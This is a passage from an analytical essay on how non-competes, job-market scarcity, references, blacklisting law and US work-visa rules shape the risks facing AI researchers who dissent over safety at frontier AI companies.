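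A non-compete clause stops someone from working for a competitor for a time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce these clauses against employees since 1872, with narrow exceptions. Since 2024, workers there have also been able to sue an employer who tries to enforce one, even if they signed it in another state. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can therefore join Anthropic the day after leaving. Non-competes have little force against people who work in California, although Fortune (2025) wrote that rival AI companies were using "strict noncompetes" to keep elite researchers.

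California's ban on noncompete agreements does not stop a company from suing a former employee who takes trade secrets to a competitor, and the company may sue the competitor too. This gives a rival reason to hesitate before hiring someone whose last employer accused them of mishandling sensitive information, even if it doubts the accusation.

London researchers have less freedom to change employers. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its British staff under non-competes of up to twelve months, with six months common among developers working on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect such an interest, and keeping a researcher's knowledge of an unreleased model from competitors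 is a fairly strong example of one. Some staff reportedly received pay while they waited, which replaces their salary but not their access to frontier AI work, and a year is a very long time to be away from it.

A dismissed dissenter may be able to escape a non-compete clause. In *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer who wrongfully dismisses someone can no longer enforce the restrictions in the contract. A dismissal is wrongful if it breaches the contract, for instance because the employer didn't give the required notice. A company that gives proper notice can still keep its non-compete, even if an employment tribunal finds the dismissal unfair.

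Secrecy about research can also make it harder for researchers to find another job. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind introduced a tougher review of its papers in 2025, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work. DeepMind says it remains committed to publishing. Universities and start-ups judge candidates largely by their published work, so researchers who can't publish their best results have less to show an employer who has never worked with them. A former colleague at a rival company, however, may already know how good they are.

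### When researchers are the scarce side

Employers have had most of the power so far, but they also need people with rare skills. If only a few people can do a job, they can make companies compete for them, and a company that loses one of them may be unable to find a replacement. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly, and theory alone doesn't determine who gets the better deal. The top of the frontier AI job market is close to this. A split can hurt both sides badly, so the outcome depends on which side could better withstand it.

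When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board reinstated him within days. The Brookings essay treats this as evidence that AI staff hold unusual power, and argues that losing them could be fatal to a company. The employees' position was strong partly because Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs, so everyone knew they had a good alternative. They were also acting together to support a popular boss whose return would protect the value of their shares. A lone researcher who criticises a popular boss has none of these advantages.

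Barret Zoph's case shows how little dismissal can hurt a sought-after individual. Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told staff in January 2026 that the company had fired him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said the hiring had been in the works for several weeks and told her staff, "We do not share these concerns." In her public post, Murati said only that the company had parted ways with him, according to *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The dispute had nothing to do with dissent over safety, but Shapiro and Stiglitz's threat fails in almost exactly this case, since a worker who moves straight to another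 good job suffers no penalty for being fired. The case also shows that a company may set aside a rival's serious accusation against someone if it wants that person enough.

Companies have been paying extraordinary sums for such people. Google spent more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most modern language models, along with part of his start-up's team. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work at DeepMind, said he was going to Anthropic. In Axios' account, these people bring judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, experience running enormous experiments, and a following among other scientists, none of which a company can get from papers or code. Because of that following, one major departure can set off others,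 which gives an employer another reason not to provoke a star.

Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have also offered some researchers large share packages that vest unusually fast, sometimes turning into cash within months. Faster vesting leaves these researchers with less unvested equity to lose, so competition for them weakens one of their employer's strongest holds over them.

A researcher who doesn't like any of the existing employers can sometimes start a new one. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to launch Discovery Loop. Each new company also gives other researchers another possible employer. But new companies can lose people quickly. Thinking Machines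 had raised about $2 billion, and at least two more of its researchers were reportedly leaving within a day of the news about Zoph. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. A dissenter's job may not be secure at a start-up that can't keep its own founders.

Researchers' bargaining power extends to company policy. Curi reported in October 2026 that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and that an OpenAI investor thought AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source was annoyed with the company and may have exaggerated, but people in Washington are unlikely to say this about engineers at an ordinary software firm. Sources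 close to the companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, so researchers were not the only cause of the change.

Even so, this evidence is enough to show that the few employers don't hold all the power. Companies that depend on a small group of people have tolerated open disagreement from them and have sometimes given way. Their scarcity lowers the expected cost of dissent by reducing p, the chance of punishment, and by improving the offers they get if they are punished anyway.

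It does not lower p to zero. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues the day before Curi's article appeared. The influence also has limits unrelated to punishment. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model they consider too risky, because executives control the budgets, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their places. Scarcity may also be temporary, because the companies are trying to automate AI research and, if they succeed, may need fewer of the people who now have the most leverage. For now, according to Axios, the race to automate has coincided with even higher pay for the few who can direct the work.

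### Stars, juniors and everyone else

Nearly all the evidence of researchers' power concerns a small elite. A company that spends $2 billion competing for Shazeer may have hundreds of applicants for a junior post. SignalFire found that new graduates made up just 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, and that the number hired had fallen by more than half since 2019. It attributed the fall more to tighter budgets than to AI, and found that companies were advertising junior posts and then filling them with experienced people. These figures predate the latest hiring boom and cover the whole technology industry, and a junior researcher with a year at OpenAI is a much stronger candidate than a new graduate. But their employer doesn't have to pay them millions to stay, and can replace them without risking a wave of resignations.

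The evidence is thinner still for policy and programme staff. Zeki's count leaves out managers, customer-facing staff and everyone in a non-technical role, so its figures showing frequent moves between companies don't cover them. SignalFire reported that non-technical teams such as recruiting, product and sales were still shrinking at big technology companies. Policy specialists have potential employers that training engineers lack, including governments, think tanks and law firms, so they may find work fairly easily. But they would earn less and would no longer know what the companies are building.

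The type of technical skill matters as much as seniority. Someone who makes models more capable has skills that every AI company can turn into revenue. Many of the people who recently left DeepMind specialised in large language models, and Meta, Microsoft and the start-ups are eager to hire such specialists. A safety researcher may be just as talented, but safety work earns money less directly and fewer companies do much of it. Government institutes, universities and evaluators such as METR also hire safety researchers, but they usually pay much less and offer less access to unreleased models.

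Many researchers who have spent years studying how large models work could probably help another company improve one, and might earn more for it. But someone who joined a frontier company because they feared what such models might do could find taking that job harder than being unemployed.

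## References, informal checks and a reputation for disloyalty

A dismissed researcher's odds of finding another frontier job depend on q, the chance that any one employer makes an offer, and on whether employers decide independently. What employers hear about the candidate affects both. The old employer knows far more about a dissenter than the new one does, and may well be angry with them. A little of what it knows or believes reaches the next company through official references, and the rest can get there informally, without the candidate knowing.

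### From one employer to the next

A formal reference is a former employer's answer to an official enquiry, usually from a human resources department or a background-checking firm. Many employers give only the dates of employment, the job title and whether they would rehire the person, according to Work Lawyers' *Job References in California*. Saying that they wouldn't rehire a researcher can do damage on its own, because the new employer hears nothing about what may have been years of excellent work. But the candidate knows the enquiry is coming and can explain the dismissal beforehand. If the reference contains a mistake, the candidate also knows which department to ask for a correction.

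An informal reference is a private enquiry about a candidate to someone the candidate did not name. A hiring manager at Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI might message a former teammate there and ask what happened. The teammate can say anything, including that the candidate was right about the security problem, that they are exhausting in meetings, or that people think they leaked. A friendly colleague can help a dissenter by explaining that the official reason for the firing was unfair, which no human resources department would do. But an unfriendly or misinformed colleague can do a lot of harm, and the candidate can't correct remarks they don't hear about.

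Mutual friends and investors have less direct knowledge of what happened. An investor with money in two AI companies might hear one company's account of a firing and repeat it at the other. The story may have lost important details, such as who made the accusation and what evidence they had, and the investor probably couldn't correct it if asked.

A press statement can reach every potential employer at once. ABC News, for example, carried OpenAI's accusation that three dismissed researchers had committed a "breach of trust". Researchers can at least see a public accusation and reply to it, but they may be unable to reply fully, because someone accused of mishandling a confidential document can hardly publish it to prove it was harmless. The company could easily correct its statement, but it would have to admit a mistake, perhaps during a legal dispute.

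On social media, colleagues and strangers can post about a dispute alongside the company and the dissenter. A careful public explanation may reassure an employer that dissenters think before they speak, but they can't remove what other people write. An employer may also search for their name before an interview and never mention what it found.

### Why formal references contain so little

A company gains almost nothing from giving a competitor a frank reference, and it can get sued for one. Harsh remarks may lead to a claim for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Misleading praise can also lead to a lawsuit. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, describes a school district that praised a former employee's work with children and left out his misconduct with them. A child he molested in his next job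 was able to sue the district for misrepresentation. A company that confirms only dates and a job title avoids both risks.

California's *Civil Code section 47* gives a former employer a defence against defamation claims when it answers a prospective employer's question about a candidate's performance or qualifications, provided it speaks without malice and on credible evidence. The former employer may also say whether it would rehire the person.

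"Malice" is difficult to prove, as the California Court of Appeal's *Noel v. River Hills Wilsons, Inc* (2003) illustrates. Brandon Noel had started working for the telephone company GTE, which hired ChoicePoint to check his background. A manager at Wilsons, a shop chain where he had worked for about two months, told ChoicePoint that he had left because of "loss prevention issues". This was false; she had been expecting a call about another former employee and confused the two. Noel sued and lost. The court held that malice requires ill will, or such weak grounds for believing a statement that making it shows reckless disregard for the other person's rights, and that the manager's honest mistake met neither test.

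Section 47 contains a useful exception for dissenters. Its protection for references doesn't cover remarks about a candidate's speech or activities that the constitution or another law protects. A company that misdescribes a candidate's report to a regulator therefore can't count on this defence. A true description still isn't defamatory. It is less clear whether the exception covers remarks about a call to a private evaluator such as METR, because the law may not protect the call.

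English law is stricter with employers. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference for a former employee. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could therefore have a claim over a careless mistake like the one in Noel's case, without having to prove malice.

Short references can both help and hurt dissenters. If a company confirms only dates and job titles for everyone, a dissenter's reference looks the same as a star employee's. But a hiring manager who learns little from the official reference has more reason to ask around privately. The court in Noel's case quoted a legal scholar's complaint that "name, rank and serial number" policies withhold good information as well as bad. A dissenter with an excellent record may need that good information more than most candidates.

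### California's law against blacklisting

Blacklisting means that several employers refuse to hire someone because of their reputation, whether or not the employers agreed to do so together. California's *Labor Code section 1050* is much narrower. It makes it a crime for an employer to use "any misrepresentation" to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting work, whether that person resigned or was fired. Under California's *Labor Code section 1054*, the victim can also sue for three times their losses without waiting for a criminal conviction.

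California's Labor Code section 1053 lets an employer give a truthful reason for a dismissal if someone specifically asks for it. If the employer volunteers the statement, or includes a mark or sign with a hidden meaning, that is *prima facie* evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless the employer rebuts it. A company that phoned its rivals to warn them about a dissenter would be taking a real legal risk.

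However, many damaging remarks fall outside this law. A true statement is not a misrepresentation, even if the speaker makes it out of spite. The former employer and the people acting for it can be liable, but a mutual friend who repeats gossip generally can't be. California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *Former Employer Preventing Subsequent Employment by Representation Lying Defense Lawyer* describes a 1974 case against the broadcaster CBS, in which a court held that section 1050 didn't cover false statements by an employee's own union because the union was not the former employer. Nakase Law Firm's *Former employer sabotaging new job* adds that the law applies only if the speaker knows the statement is false and makes it to a prospective employer, not just to colleagues.

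Section 1050 also doesn't cover a company that acts on what it hears. Suppose three AI companies each hear an honest but mistaken rumour about a researcher and separately decide not to interview them. That is blacklisting in the sense used here, and it could end the researcher's career in frontier AI without anyone breaking this law. Some states define a blacklist more broadly. One definition in Nolo's *State Blacklisting Laws* covers any understanding between employers to pass on names to keep people out of work, even one that is only spoken or implied. But the three companies have no such understanding, so this definition wouldn't cover them either.

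### Why private remarks are hard to prove

A researcher who suspects that a bad informal reference led to a job rejection must first confirm that the conversation took place and find out roughly what the speaker said. To challenge it, they then have to show that the remark was a false statement of fact, which is difficult if it was "I'd be careful with that one". They also need evidence of the speaker's state of mind, and have to show that they were rejected because of the remark and not because of a weak interview or a better candidate.

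Noel had unusually good evidence. ChoicePoint had written the false statement down, GTE gave him a copy, and the manager admitted her mistake, apologised and offered him a job. He still lost on the issue of malice, and would have had trouble proving causation too, since the GTE employee who dismissed him testified that she did it because he had misstated his criminal record. A rejected AI researcher would rarely have anything like ChoicePoint's report. A phone call between friends leaves no record of what they said, and the company that rejected the researcher has no reason to get involved in the lawsuit.

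Suing over an official reason for dismissal isn't easy either. Crowell & Moring's *California Employee Accused of Discrimination Barred from Proceeding With Own Discrimination* describes the case of Mr McGrory, who denied his employer's claim that he had been uncooperative during an internal investigation. The law protected the claim because one person at the company had made it to another with an interest in the matter, so the employer won. But it first had to pay for depositions and years of legal work, which helps explain why cautious companies prefer to say nothing. A dissenter who sued would face similar costs with much less money.

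### How much a label should worry an employer

Suppose a company has publicly said that one of its former researchers "mishandled sensitive information". The next employer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate how likely the researcher is to leak secrets. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of candidates would leak secrets, and that companies make this accusation against half of the leakers and 1% of everyone else.

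Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 would leak, and 100 of those carry the label. Of the 9,800 who wouldn't leak, 98 carry it too. So 198 candidates have the label, and 100 of them are leakers:

**chance that a labelled candidate would leak = 100 ÷ (100 + 98) ≈ 51%**

Only one innocent candidate in a hundred gets the label, but innocent candidates are so much more numerous that they make up almost half of those who have it. For the employer, a labelled candidate still has a 51% chance of leaking, compared with 2% for candidates overall and about 1% for those without the label.

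The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Candidates who would leak | Leakers who get the label | Others who get the label | Chance that a labelled candidate would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.2% | 84% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 20% | 1% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The third column matters most for dissenters, because a company may be much more willing to apply the label to honest critics than to other honest employees. If it labels 20% of honest dissenters, and dissenters are no more likely than other people to leak, a labelled dissenter has only about a 5% chance of being a leaker. A rival that knew this could almost ignore the label, but rivals can only guess how often a company mislabels its critics, and they may also suspect that dissenters leak more than other people. If 10% of dissenters would leak,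 the chance that a labelled dissenter is a leaker rises to 22%.

A phrase like "mishandled sensitive information" is also vague. It could describe a person who sold model weights to a competitor or one who sent an evaluator a document containing a paragraph that should have been removed. A prospective employer would presumably treat these cases very differently, but the old employer may refuse to say which happened, and the researcher may be legally unable to.

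An employer then has to weigh the risk of a leak against the candidate's value. Suppose a leak would cost the company $10 million. At a 51% chance of a leak, the expected loss from hiring a labelled candidate is about $5.1 million, compared with $0.1 million for an unlabelled one. The label would therefore lose the job for a researcher worth $2 million more to the company than the next-best applicant, but not for one worth $20 million more. So an accusation can shut out an ordinary researcher and barely affect an exceptional one, even if every employer believes it equally.

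### When every employer hears the same thing

A shared label also makes refusals correlated, so a candidate refused by one employer is more likely to be refused by others. Suppose an employer makes an offer half the time if it disregards the label and 2% of the time if it believes it. If each employer is equally likely to believe or disregard the label, the average chance of an offer is 26%.

| | Chance of at least one offer from 5 employers | From 50 employers |
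|---|---|---|
| Each makes up its own mind about the label | 78% | Over 99% |
| All believe it or all disregard it | 53% | 82% |

The average employer is equally favourable in both rows, but in the second the candidate's chances depend largely on a single judgment. If that judgment goes against them, applying to all five employers gives them only a 10% chance of any offer.

Employers can make this worse by counting the same evidence twice. In the first Bayes example, the label was 50 times as common among leakers as among others, which raised the probability of a leak to 51%. Suppose a hiring manager reads the accusation in the news and then hears it from an investor. If she treats these as independent and equally informative reports, her estimate will rise to 98%. But if the investor got the story from the same company or the same article, her estimate should stay at 51%.

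A company that learns that two rivals have turned a candidate down may treat the refusals as evidence against the candidate, even though the rivals may have known no more than it does. Economists call this an information cascade. It can happen without any conspiracy or ill will when employers sensibly pay attention to one another's decisions but can't see the reasons for them. A single employer can break the cascade by investigating for itself and hiring the person, because the next employer can then look at how that worked out.

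### What a rival gains and risks by hiring a dissenter

Rivals have good reasons to investigate. They could hire a skilled person whom other companies may be undervaluing, and permanently deprive a competitor of that person. A company that wants a reputation for safety may also benefit from publicly hiring someone who left another company over safety, and the hire might help it attract other worried researchers.

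A rival company may fear that a dissenter it hires will criticize it too. How reasonable this fear is depends on what the dissenter objected to. A researcher who complained that OpenAI broke a particular promise could be an attractive recruit for a company that has kept a similar one, but someone who thinks no company should build such powerful AI systems would presumably have the same complaint about any new employer. Executives may also worry that hiring a competitor's whistleblower would make it awkward to punish their own.

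Researchers also risk being sued over trade secrets, which can deter rivals from hiring them. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging that they stole trade secrets, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

I would expect these incentives to favour dissenters with rare technical skills and specific complaints.

### Barret Zoph

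The firing of Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, also shows how an accusation can spread outside a company. Mira Murati reportedly told her staff that Zoph had engaged in "unethical conduct", and unnamed sources passed the accusation to a reporter. OpenAI hired Zoph the day he was fired, and Gizmodo reports that the company announced the hire about an hour after Murati publicly confirmed his departure.

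OpenAI's version also leaked. In a memo to staff, its executive Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. The Information described the two companies' accounts as "two different narratives". Gizmodo reported that sources close to Thinking Machines had alleged to *Wired* that Zoph shared confidential information with competitors. Zoph did not comment to Kahn and Goldman, and none of this coverage establishes that the allegation is true.

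Within a few days, the accusation had spread through an internal announcement, anonymous sources, social media and a rival's memo. In August 2026, Zoph still got his second frontier job since the accusation, as vice president of research at Google DeepMind, although such a label should in principle deter other AI companies, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*.

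Both companies had more information about Zoph than the label. He had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines, and had earlier spent six years at Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, so people at each company could judge him from experience. They could also see that Thinking Machines had a reason to be angry about losing a co-founder to a competitor. OpenAI may have had its own motive. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring its prominent staff.

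Zoph's two jobs show that a serious accusation doesn't automatically exclude someone from frontier AI, but they are weak evidence about dissenters. He was a senior researcher whom OpenAI, by its own account, was already recruiting. A junior safety researcher who loses a job without warning has no such offer waiting, and may have no former colleagues in a position to hire them. Zoph's dispute also wasn't about dissent. OpenAI could see his departure as a competitor's problem, but every AI company has something to fear from an employee who takes safety concerns to outsiders.

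### Whether AI companies blacklist dissenters

None of the disputes at AI companies described so far includes a proven case of blacklisting. This is only weak evidence that blacklisting doesn't happen, because successful blacklisting would usually leave little trace. The target would get a series of polite rejections, as an unlucky candidate would.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence against blacklisting if blacklisting rarely becomes public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that frontier AI companies have blacklisted a dissenter. If blacklisting would become public 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the lack of a proven case should lower their estimate to about 8%. If it would become public only 5% of the time, their estimate should fall only to about 29%. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for informal blacklisting, because private remarks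 are so hard to prove. An organised list with many users would be more likely to come out eventually.

Even an organised blacklist can stay hidden for years. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers, including some who had raised safety concerns. The association had operated since 1993, and more than 40 companies had used its files. Many of the workers had long suspected that something was keeping them out of jobs, but they couldn't prove it until the regulator seized the files.

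British construction firms hired many workers they didn't know, so a central list was useful to them. The few frontier AI companies can ask a candidate's former colleagues instead. They also compete much harder for staff, which gives each of them a reason to ignore the others' warnings. The British case therefore doesn't make a secret list of AI workers likely.

Dissenters can also mistake ordinary rejections for blacklisting. Frontier companies reject most applicants, including very good ones, and someone who has just lost a job in a bitter dispute may understandably blame the dispute for later rejections. Comparing dissenters with similar researchers who left quietly would give better evidence, by showing whether the dissenters took longer to find work or ended up further from frontier AI. With so few public dissenters, even that comparison could miss a substantial effect.

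## Work visas and the right to stay in the country

Most dismissed researchers can keep looking for a job until their savings run out. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the old job also has a legal deadline, usually 60 days in the United States. In September 2026, the government proposed abolishing this grace period. The deadline can force even a well-paid researcher, who could normally afford a slow job search, to leave the country.

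Nobody seems to have published the share of frontier researchers who are foreign-born or the share who are on visas. The nearest well-known figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that looked at where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference had studied. Among top researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those from abroad have presumably since become permanent residents or citizens. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, the usual kind in the technology industry, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That is about 4% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but the count excludes every other kind of visa, and some of the 219 may have left.

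### American visas and what ties them to the employer

An employer sponsors a foreign worker by filing a petition with the government, and the worker's visa depends on that petition. The visa permits the worker to do a particular job at a particular company, so the company can end that permission by ending the job, without accusing the worker of anything or asking immigration officers to act.

The H-1B is for jobs that need specialised knowledge. It lasts up to three years at a time and normally six in all. Companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 new places a year, while universities and some research nonprofits can hire outside that cap. The O-1, for people with "extraordinary ability", suits researchers with prizes or heavily cited papers and has no annual limit. The L-1 lets a company move an employee from a foreign office to an American one, for example from Google DeepMind in London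 to California. Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions can use the TN. Recent graduates of American universities often work on their student visas through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lasts a year, or three years for most science and technology degrees.

| Status | What a new employer must do | When work can start |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | File its own petition | As soon as it files |
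| O-1 | File its own petition | After approval |
| L-1 | Find the worker a different status | Depends on that status |
| TN | Support a new application | After approval |
| OPT | Usually no petition, but some paperwork for the two extra years | Usually at once |

In an H-1B "transfer", the new employer files its own petition rather than taking over the old one. Under a rule called portability, the worker can start the new job without waiting for a decision. The old employer can't block the move and doesn't have to know about it. A worker who already has a place under the cap generally doesn't have to enter the lottery again.

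A dissenter on an L-1 visa is much worse off, because the visa covers only transfers within one company. Someone who came from DeepMind's London office on an L-1 couldn't use it to work at Anthropic. Anthropic would have to get them an H-1B through the lottery, which could mean waiting until the following October, or show that they qualify for an O-1.

Graduates on OPT can change employers fairly easily, and may spend up to 90 days without work in the first year. But their work permission soon runs out, and then they need a company to sponsor a longer-term visa. A graduate with four months left depends on the employer's goodwill as much as anyone on H-1B. Liang's *Immigration Regulations as Frame of Reference*, an interview study of people on OPT, describes their central problem as a trade-off between an insecure job and an insecure legal status. The rules tightened on 15 September 2026,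 when fixed periods of admission and shorter grace periods took effect for students, according to Faegre Drinker's *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status Effective September 15, 2026* (2026).

### The queue for a green card

A green card gives permanent residence, and its holder can work for any employer or none. Most employees get one through their company, in three stages. The company first tests the labour market to show that no qualified American is available, a process called PERM. It then petitions for the worker. Finally, the worker applies for the green card once a place is free. People born in any one country can normally take no more than 7% of the places each year, so those born in India often wait more than a decade and those born in China several years.

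The company decides whether and when to start a worker's green-card case, which gives it a way to punish a dissenter without firing them. A worker can extend an H-1B beyond six years only if that case is far enough along. A manager could keep postponing the first stage for a dissenting researcher until the six years ran out, and the delay would look like ordinary slowness.

The queue for permanent residency ties many workers to their jobs less than economists have feared. *Permanent Residency and the Job Mobility of High-Skilled Immigrants* gives the usual reason for the worry, that workers can't switch jobs without losing their place in line. But once the government has approved the company's petition, a worker who changes jobs generally keeps that place, although the next employer has to repeat the first two stages. A worker whose final application has been pending for 180 days can move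 to a similar job without repeating them. Dismissal therefore does the most damage before the government has approved the petition.

Getting a green card has become harder. Rahman reports that the Trump administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from PERM. The administration also paused immigrant visa appointments at American missions abroad while it introduced a new training programme, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). An offer from Microsoft, one of the larger AI employers, is therefore worth less to a researcher who still needs a green card, even with an excellent salary.

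### The sixty days after a dismissal

Suppose a company dismisses Priya, a hypothetical safety researcher on an H-1B visa, and her last day is 1 March. She may stay for 60 days, until 30 April, or until her authorised stay ends if that comes sooner. She can't work during that time, and she gets only one such grace period for each period of authorised stay. Shen (2026), in the US Chamber of Commerce's formal comment on the proposed rule, adds that officials can shorten or refuse the grace period in individual cases. Resigning, even publicly over safety, would give her no more time than being dismissed.

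A new employer has to file its petition by 30 April. Before that, the Department of Labor must certify the pay and conditions, which takes about seven working days, and the company's lawyers need time to prepare the case. Priya therefore needs a firm offer by about the middle of April. If none comes, she can apply to stay as a visitor or a student, or leave. Her husband and children have the same deadline, because their status depends on hers. Her old employer must offer to pay the reasonable cost of her journey home, but she would still have to deal with her lease and take her child out of school.

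Priya's old employer has some control over this timetable, because the 60 days normally start after the last day for which it pays her. Keeping her on the payroll for another month would probably give her another month to search. A company could offer that month in its exit papers in return for a promise not to criticise it, and for someone in Priya's position the offer could be more persuasive than money. Nothing public suggests that a frontier AI company has made such an offer.

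### The proposal to abolish the grace period

On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed to remove the grace period. Workers on H-1B, O-1, L-1 and TN visas and their families would generally have to leave the country as soon as the worker's job ended. The same would apply to several smaller groups, such as treaty traders and investors and Australians in specialised jobs.

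DHS wants to restore "a direct relationship" between a worker's status and the job that justified it, according to the official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). It also argues that no statute requires the grace period and that administering it takes up officials' time, as IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026) reports. DHS presumes that companies that lose staff will offer the jobs to equally qualified Americans or petition for foreign workers again. The grace period dates only from January 2017, and the immigration law firm Manifest Law (2026) describes the plan as a return to the earlier standard. Before 2017, officials could overlook a short gap between jobs, but workers could not count on it.

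The Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, objects that DHS created the grace period under the same statutory power that it now cites to abolish it. The Chamber also doubts that abolishing it would save officials much work. DHS points to more than 1.9 million petitions and applications since the start of fiscal year 2018 that might have needed a check, but Shen notes that it doesn't say how many needed more than a first look. Workers who lost their jobs would hurry to apply for visitor status, and officials couldn't decide a new employer's petition until they had approved that application, so they would have to handle two linked cases instead of one petition. *Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also comes out against the change after comparing costs and benefits in three scenarios.

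The proposal would strengthen each company's hold over its current foreign staff, but companies also want to hire from one another, which may explain why businesses oppose it. Shen describes recently separated workers as a talent pipeline. Under the proposal, a company that wanted to hire Priya would have to wait for a decision on its petition, and then for her to get a visa, travel and be readmitted, before she could start. This would make employers less able to compete for dismissed workers, and weak competition for workers is one of the main conditions for monopsony power.

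Under the proposed rule, Priya would have no grace period on 2 March. She would need to already have another status or have filed an application, which is hard to arrange if the dismissal comes as a surprise. If she left the country, she could return on a new employer's H-1B petition, usually without another lottery, but she might need a new visa stamp, and the wait can be long. In December 2025 consulates were reporting delays of up to several months, and lawyers for Google and Apple advised some visa holders not to travel (Allyn, 2025, *Apple, Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S.*).

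The plan had drawn 31,383 public comments when the comment period closed on the night of 10 November. It can't take effect until DHS has considered them and issued a final rule with a starting date, as the law firm Fragomen explains. There was no sign of a final rule by early December, so the 60 days still apply. But a researcher deciding whether to speak now may have to consider what the rule will be in six months, since a dispute with an employer can easily last that long.

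### The odds of an offer in time

The formula for the chance of getting at least one offer from several employers also works for several months of searching. If people have a 30% chance of finding a job each month, 51% find one within two months. On the day they are fired, only those who already had an offer have found one.

| Monthly chance of an offer | Within 45 days | Within two months | Within six months |
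|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% | 51% | 88% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 91% | Over 99% |

The 45-day column is probably more realistic for Priya, because paperwork has to follow an offer. In the 30% row, she has a 41% chance of finding work within those 45 days, while an American colleague with six months of savings has an 88% chance of finding it before the money runs out. The two may be equally good researchers with equally good prospects.

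The visa deadline may dominate a junior researcher's decision about whether to dissent but hardly matter to a rich colleague, because its effect depends on what else they could lose. Suppose a junior researcher would lose $300,000 in equity, pay and later earnings if fired, and another $500,000 if forced to leave the country. If the grace period gives them a 51% chance of getting an offer in time, the expected visa loss is $245,000 and the total expected loss is $545,000. Without a grace period, the total is $800,000. For a senior colleague who would lose $3.2 million anyway, the same visa risk raises the total by only 8% with the grace period and 16% without it.

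The $800,000 figure is too high for anyone who could soon return with a new sponsor and too low for people who would not give up things like a spouse's career for any amount of money.

### Fees for a new sponsor

Fees affect how willing another company is to take over the sponsorship. In September 2025, President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. In June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee, which he considered a tax that Congress had never authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The administration has appealed, and another judge had earlier upheld the fee, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in late October that court orders still blocked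 its collection.

In August DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265, under different legal authority, for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual cap. Across 85,000 places, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion, which matches the yearly revenue that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) gives for the proposal. Comments closed on 24 September.

Someone like Priya should not have to pay the new fee, because it would not apply to a change of employer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). It would apply to people who need their first H-1B under the cap, including many graduates on OPT and anyone trying to switch from an L-1. The fee is about what Anthropic spends on one employee in a month, which is more than $100,000. A start-up or a small safety organisation might well choose an American candidate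 instead. The fee could therefore leave foreign graduates more dependent on the richest AI companies, although universities would not have to pay it, as AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy, points out. The law firm adds that the government was also considering a $100,000 fee on OPT.

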